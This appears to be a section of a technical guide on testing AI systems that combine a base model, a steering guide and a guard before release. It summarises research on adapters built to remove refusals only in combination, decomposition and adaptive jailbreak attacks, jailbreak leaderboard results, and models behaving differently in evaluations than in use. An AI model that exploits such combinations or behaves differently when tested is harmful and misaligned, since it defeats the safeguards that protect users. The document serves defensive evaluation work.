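An untrusted supplier can design parts that pass tests separately but are unsafe together. *Colluding LoRA* (2026) demonstrated this with adapters, small files of weight changes that users add to a model to give it a new skill or style. The paper describes two adapters that each looked useful and kept the model's refusals almost intact. With both loaded, the model answered ordinary harmful requests without a jailbreak.

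On AdvBench requests, Qwen2.5 7B had an attack success rate of 0% with either adapter alone. With both, the rate was 100% according to Llama Guard 3 and 91.1% according to another classifier. Llama 3 8B reached 98.2%. Refusals of harmless requests stayed between 0.4% and 3.0%, so a test of usefulness would not have revealed the problem. Success rates were lower on HarmBench, probably because the researchers had trained the adapters on AdvBench.

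*LoRango* (2026) found the same weakness in image generators. Matched pairs of adapters produced the attacker's chosen change 97.9% and 98.7% of the time on two models, compared with 2.8% to 4.6% for adapters loaded alone. The effect mostly cancelled out in mismatched pairs, so testing an adapter with a different partner could also miss the attack.

A public repository with 10,000 adapters contains about 50 million possible pairs, far too many to test, but an operator needs to test only the combinations in use. Both studies concern adapters that change a single model's weights, and neither tested a separate guide. However, a supplier who knows which base model an operator uses could try to build a guide that misbehaves only when paired with that model. Good behavior with a different base model would be weak evidence against such an attack.

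Components can also be dangerous together without any tampering. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents, each unable to reach a forbidden goal alone, may reach it by combining their capabilities. In the simplest case, the goal requires two capabilities and each agent has only one of them. The proof does not estimate how often this happens in practice, but it shows that passing separate tests does not guarantee in general that the agents are safe together.

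*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) reports an early measurement, in which models were asked to write programs with deliberate security flaws. Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone, and Llama 2 70B succeeded at most 3% of the time, but together they succeeded 43% of the time. Claude did only harmless work, so its safeguards did not fail. The gain was smaller when the weaker model was Mixtral 8x7B, which succeeded 25% of the time alone and 31% with Claude's help. The tasks were synthetic, and GPT-4 judged the results.

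In that case, the adversary combines the models, and the provider of the stronger one sees only harmless requests, so improving that model's refusals would not help much. The provider has to estimate what its model adds to the weaker models an adversary can already obtain.

### Defences that change other risks

Component scores can also go out of date when a developer retrains one part. Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, studied 32 models that developers had trained to reduce one kind of risk (harmful answers, bias or privacy leaks) and measured how the other kinds had changed. The table counts statistically significant changes.

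| Models | Comparisons | Another risk rose | Another risk fell | No significant change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 trained by the researchers | 97 | 42 | 37 | 18 |
| 14 released by the defences' developers | 69 | 41 | 8 | 20 |

Privacy training made Llama 3.2 1B comply with 35% more harmful instructions. A similar amount of training on arithmetic reduced compliance by 6%, so further training alone does not explain the increase. Results also depended on the type of test. After safety training, a Mistral model was no more likely to answer direct requests for private information, but researchers extracted 60% more email addresses from its training data.

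Of the 166 comparisons, 77% showed a significant change, but this figure does not measure how serious the changes were. Some significant changes were only a few percent of the original score, and about eight comparisons would have appeared significant by chance. In the researchers' own models, side effects were nearly as likely to be good as bad.

Meng and colleagues' results matter for a guide tuned to a particular base model, although they did not test external filters or combined systems. If privacy training makes the base model answer more harmful requests, the old guide strength may be too low, even with the guide and its settings unchanged. The operator should repeat the joint safety tests after retraining either model for any purpose. Some changes may also happen without notice. In 50 of 112 batches in Yang's study, the provider supplied a different version of one judge from the one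 requested, so testers should record which version actually answers.

### Which component scores to rely on

For a guard that only blocks, the most useful component score is its miss rate on the harmful responses that the base model produced. A tester can save those responses and run the guard on them, adding the original prompts if the guard reads prompts as well. A guard's average benchmark score is a poor substitute, because many of the harmful texts in a benchmark come from requests that the base model would have refused.

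This method works for known attacks on a guard that leaves the base model's text unchanged. It does not work for reweighting guides, because the text to be tested exists only when both models run together. It partly works for reward models that choose among drafts. A tester can score saved drafts, but the reward model's average accuracy does not show how often it prefers the harmful ones.

| Who uses or supplies the system | Informative component scores | What only a joint test can show |
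|---|---|---|
| Honest users | False alarms of each blocking guard, which set a minimum for the system | Over-refusal when any safeguard changes what the model writes |
| Attackers who reuse known attacks | The guard's miss rate on responses that beat the base model | Attack success with a reweighting guide |
| Attackers who adapt to the system | Results that reveal a part with no effect | Attack success against the full system |
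| A supplier who may have tampered with a part | Few, because the supplier can prepare for separate tests | Behaviour of the exact models, files and settings in use |
| Attackers who add models of their own | The model's skill at harmless steps of a dangerous task | The harm possible with the best outside models |

A bad component score is more informative than a good one when the attacker can adapt. The attacker needs only one harmful response that the base model readily writes and the guard misses. If the guard catches a response, the attacker can try another wording, and the score does not measure how many attempts it will take to get past the guard.

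## Planning the test of the whole system and setting a pass mark

Separate scores for a base model and its guide can leave the combined system's failure rate very uncertain, so the decision to release it should rest on a test of the two running together. The tester should choose the pass mark before seeing any results, since afterwards it is tempting to pick one that the system happens to meet. The work goes in this order:

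1. Fix the exact configuration.
2. List what the adversary controls.
3. Test the base model and the guide separately.
4. Send the same requests to the whole system.
5. Have outside experts attack the system, knowing how it works.
6. Measure over-refusal.
7. Compare the results with the pass mark and decide.
8. Repeat the tests after any change to either model or to the guide strength.

### The configuration and the adversary

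A test result applies only to the configuration that was tested. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) describes a simple way to check that the live system still matches it. The operator lists every component with a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if the file does. Later, the operator compares this list with one taken from the live system. Without the comparison, a system can pass a test of its outputs while running a component that nobody approved.

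The paper's list covers the model, tokenizer, system prompt, tools, retrieved documents and supporting software. A combined system also needs entries for the guide's files, the guide strength, the order of truncation and steering, the blocking threshold and the sampling settings. If another company hosts one of the models, the operator cannot hash that model's files and has to record the version given in each response instead.

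The list of what the adversary controls should include accounts and retries as well as the type of access. An attacker can split a dangerous task into harmless-looking questions and spread them over several accounts. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) tested this attack on 91 tasks. If attackers can retry, see the result and pool answers from accounts that the service cannot link, even an ideal defender cannot keep both attack success and refusals of harmless requests low. A pass mark therefore means little unless it states how many accounts and attempts the attacker gets.

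### The same requests for the parts and the whole

Sending the same requests to the base model and the whole system shows which failures steering removed and which it caused. Suppose the base model gives harmful answers to 30 of 300 requests and the whole system does so for 12. If the base model refused 5 of those 12, the steering model or the rule that combines the two models' outputs caused 5 new failures, which can't be seen from the totals alone.

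Each request should appear in several wordings. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, reworded benchmark questions and placed them in simulated workplaces. Across 18 models, counting only the worst result for each question instead of the average lowered safety scores by 14 to 37 points. Part of that drop is arithmetic, because the lowest of several noisy scores is always below their average. Still, an attacker will use whichever wording works, so the worst result is closer to the actual risk.

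The judge, the model that grades the responses, also needs checking. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments, the judge sometimes refused to grade a response. Counting those refusals as safe responses would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 percentage points for each defence. A person should read any response that the judge refuses to grade.

Small differences in score between two versions of a system may also be meaningless. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) collected the improvements that papers report on benchmarks scored by a language model and found them about as large as the measurement error. Adding questions barely reduces that error, so a tester should not choose between two guide strengths based on a slight difference in a judge's average score.

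### How many requests to send

If a system fails on 1% of requests, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent requests is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A test of 300 requests with no failures therefore rules out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. For other sample sizes, this upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of requests.

Requiring a perfect result can reject systems whose failure rate is acceptably low. A larger test that allows a few failures gives the same protection against a 1% failure rate and passes more of these systems.

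| Failures allowed | Requests needed to rule out 1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% | 46% |

Whether 1% is low enough depends on the harm and the number of attempts. If adversaries make 10,000 attempts a year, a 1% rate means 100 harmful answers. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 requests without a failure.

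The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble what attackers will send. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a case where both assumptions mattered. An outside firm tested the automatic safety check in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 72 scenarios, ten times each, and recorded no successful attacks. That result would rule out success rates above 0.4% if all 720 trials were independent, but counting each scenario only once, it rules out only rates above about 4%, and only for scenarios of the same kind. A researcher then designed a new attack that succeeded about 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample.

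*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies this reasoning to choosing a guard's instructions. The operator sets a maximum rate of missed attacks, and the method searches for instructions that let through as many harmless requests as possible, with a statistical certificate that the miss rate stays below that maximum. The certificate does not cover inputs that differ from the sample or attackers who adapt to the guard, so it can replace a test on known attacks but not the experts' test.

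### A worked deployment

A hypothetical health-information service for the public combines an open-weight base model, a small reweighting guide at strength 1.5 and a guard model that reads the finished answer. Users can send only text, but they can retry and open several accounts. The operator chose the strength using a separate set of requests, because picking the best of several strengths on the final test would make the chosen strength look safer than it is.

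The operator sends 773 harmful requests, each five times, using known attacks. A request counts as a failure if even one of its five answers is harmful, and people read every answer that is not a plain refusal. Outside experts then get full documentation, 40 target requests and one working day for each request. The operator also makes the guide or the guard fail 200 times during live conversations.

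| Test | Pass mark | Base model alone | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks that succeeded, of 773 | At most 3 | 232 | 2 | 1 |
| Sensitive but harmless requests refused, of 1,000 | At most 50 | 14 | 31 | 46 |
| Targets on which the experts succeeded, of 40 | 0 | Not tested | 6 | 0 |
| Unchecked answers during 200 simulated failures | 0 | Not applicable | 3 | 0 |

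The operator ran the guard on the base model's harmful answers, and the guard missed answers to 23 of the 232 requests. The base model and the guard would therefore have failed on 3% of the known attacks without the reweighting guide. Adding the guide cut the failures to 2, within the pass mark.

The experts still succeeded on 6 of their 40 targets, mostly in a language that the small guide handled poorly. The operator retrained the guide and the guard on that language and corrected the software that had let unchecked answers through. Because both models had changed, the operator repeated all the tests, replacing the requests used for the repair with new ones. Over-refusal rose but stayed within its limit.

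The revised version passes, but only for text-only access with these models and settings. Even for the same experts with the same time, and targets chosen at random, the true success rate could still be as high as about 7% after no successes on 40 targets.

Repeating the test also weakens the pass mark. A system with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing the test on known attacks. If the operator tests it five times with fresh requests, and the changes made between rounds do not help, the chance of at least one pass is 23%. The release record should therefore list the failed rounds along with the final one.

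### Whether better scores mean a safer deployment

In September 2026, Wu, Zhang and Yu argued that better safeguard scores do not show that a deployment is safer. Experiments from the same autumn support this claim for scores based on a fixed set of attacks.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested a guard that checks web pages for planted instructions before an AI agent reads them. The guard blocked 94.5% of the original attack pages. But when the attacker could adapt over 64 attempts, attacks still succeeded on 84.2% of the 1,024 tasks, compared with 93.6% without the guard. The guard also flagged 6.9% of clean pages and reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 97.9% to 91.2%.

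A guard can also score better against attacks and still be the worse choice. *TACT-Bench* (2026) compared two guards for agents that use tools. Policy-Guard reduced failures under attack by 9.41%, slightly more than Tool-Guard's 8.56%. However, Policy-Guard blocked 18% to 38% of the legitimate actions that would have changed something. It also made all six agents less competent at harmless tasks, whereas Tool-Guard made five of the six more competent.

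*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes stronger attacks that adapted to published defences and got past them, which is why the procedure calls for outside experts.

When the attacker has adapted to the final system, a better score is evidence of a better defense. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) reran its original attack process against the finished guard, using the same number of samples and rounds of refinement to keep the comparison fair. Attack success fell in all six risk categories, from 43.3% to 8.3% for privacy but only from 53.3% to 43.3% in the most difficult category. Reporting each category separately shows where the guard helps least.

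### The AI Security Leaderboard

In July 2026, the nonprofit research organisation FAR.AI launched a public ranking of how well the safeguards of commercial AI systems resist attack. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested models through their providers' APIs in June and July 2026, so the results cover each provider's filters as well as the model's training. They built attacks from 67 known techniques and used 360 harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

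An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of the five domains. To save money, testing was done in stages. Each attack was tried on 8 requests per domain, then on 24 others if it worked on at least half, and on the full set only if it again worked on at least half. An attack with a true success rate of 75% would pass the first screen about 97% of the time, so the method discards few good attacks.

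| Model | Universal attacks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost per universal attack found | Estimated cost of finding one, by domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102–$206; none found in biology |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307–$581; none found in biology |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | Above $14,200 |

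The costs come from the random search. The last column discounts near-duplicates and includes the cost of confirming that an attack is reliable, so "under $300" for Gemini depends on the costing method. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, also describes the $58 attack on Grok as working in every domain, but the technical report required success in only one domain. Neither search found a universal biological attack on Grok 4.5.

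The report uses the rule of three to get its floor of $14,200. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the share that would work is probably below 0.3%, and the floor is the cost of searching for a working combination at that rate. The report gives the same figure whether the attacker screens each combination on 8 requests first or tests it on 103 straight away. But by the report's formula, screening should make the search about 13 times cheaper when nearly every combination fails, which would put the floor nearer $1,100. The $14,200 figure is therefore unreliable, though correcting it would not change the ranking.

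The automated judge's errors matter more for biology. It missed 23.6% of the successful attacks that people had identified, so an attack that worked on every request would score about 76%, just above the threshold. In biology it missed 33%, so the same attack would score about 67%, below the threshold. The lack of universal biological attacks on Grok and Gemini is therefore weak evidence that their biological safeguards are strong. The problem is less serious for the two best models, since people who read 200 responses from earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models found no successful attacks.

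Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, objected that the results are not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security. That is correct, and Timm and colleagues list many of the gaps. They excluded attacks that adapt to the model's responses, did not test agents and did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. But an incomplete test can still establish a weakness, so the gaps cast more doubt on the good results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol than on the bad results for Gemini.

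All four providers' systems may have changed since July, and newer models have replaced several of those tested. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has results for two November releases. Each attack attempt had a 5.7% chance of success against Gemini 4 Neon on chemical weapons and 6.2% on biological weapons, compared with 1.4% against GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts on chemical weapons would be 44% for Gemini and 13% for GPT-6.2 Astra. These rates can't be compared with counts of universal attacks, so they don't show how much Gemini has improved.

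### A minimum standard and a common one

FAR.AI turned its test into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model must resist known and easily discovered combinations of the listed techniques well enough that none works reliably. A system that fails lacks defences that other developers already use, but passing shows much less because the standard covers only fixed attacks in a few domains. An operator could use the standard to reject a system before paying for expert attacks.

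The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) makes seven broader recommendations in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. It asks developers to report results on shared benchmarks, including false alarms on harmless requests, and to say how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards. They would report on each major deployment separately, since one model may have different safeguards on different platforms. They would also strengthen safeguards as models become more capable, reassess them after new findings and give vetted researchers wider access under extra oversight.

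| | FAR.AI's Minimal Standard | GovAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Five domains, including cyber | Biology only |
| Harmless requests | Outside the ranking | False alarms reported |
| What gets a result | A model behind its provider's API | Each major deployment |
| Status | In use, with published results | Recommendations and a preliminary framework |

GovAI's approach suits combined systems better, because the same base model can be safe with one steering model and unsafe with another, but a tester can apply FAR.AI's now. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) fills one gap with an index that scores refusals of harmful requests together with answers to harmless ones, and includes a test under common attacks. Like an F1 score, the index combines two kinds of error, so a pass mark should set separate limits for answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

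Neither approach settles how serious a single successful attack is. Ferreira reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026) that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed rating jailbreaks by the capability they unlock, their scope and how easy they are to use. An operator could use such ratings to decide which failures block a release outright and which only count towards a limit.

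### What to log in service

Tests before release may not predict how a system behaves in use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar real situations. All six behaved safely less often in the evaluations. Telling an agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did, and a wrong description shifted the results in the opposite direction. A tester should therefore compare the test results with a sample of real conversations instead of assuming that the tests are too strict or too lenient.

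For each request, the operator should log:

- the versions of both models, the guide strength and the blocking threshold
- the KL divergence between the models over the first few tokens, and between the steered distribution and the base model's
- the guard's score and which component blocked the request
- retries after a block, by account
- response time, errors and any switch to a backup

A sudden change in disagreement between the two models should trigger an alarm. Suppose their early KL divergence averages 0.20 per request, with a standard deviation of 0.30. Over 1,000 requests an hour, chance moves the average by only about 0.01, so a rise to 0.25 almost certainly has a cause other than chance, such as a software update, new kinds of users or an attack. But if one account sends 20 requests that average 1.0, the hourly average rises only to about 0.22, so the operator also has to calculate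 the average for each account.

A sudden fall is just as important. If the divergence between the models drops to zero, the software may have loaded the base model in place of the guide. If the models still differ but the steered distribution matches the base model's, someone may have set the guide strength to zero. Sending the same test requests every day helps distinguish a change in the system from a change in its users.

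### When the guide is unavailable

An operator has to decide in advance what happens when the guide crashes or responds too slowly. If the system fails open, the base model answers without the guide. In one of *TACT-Bench*'s test runs, Policy-Guard failed open on 22 checks, which made its protection look slightly better than it was. Failing open is especially risky if an adversary can overload the guide, because an attack that slows the guide then also removes the safeguard.

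AI in Testing Daily's *Testing External AI Guardrails End-to-End* (2026), a set of notes for software testers, recommends that the application stop safely and log the failure. It also recommends checking that no background task can bypass the guard by calling the model directly. Before turning on blocking, the operator can run the guard in a mode that only records its decisions, to see how it handles ordinary traffic.

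If the service stops whenever the guide is unavailable, a guide that is available 99.9% of the time would take it down for nearly nine hours a year. A second copy of the guide reduces this downtime, and so does a simpler backup, such as a safety-aligned model that handles only low-risk subjects. The backup is a different combined system and needs its own test. If a reweighting guide fails halfway through a response, the software should stop there, because the base model would otherwise write the rest alone. The software doesn't need to stop when a drafter used with the exact acceptance rule fails, because the large model can safely continue without it.
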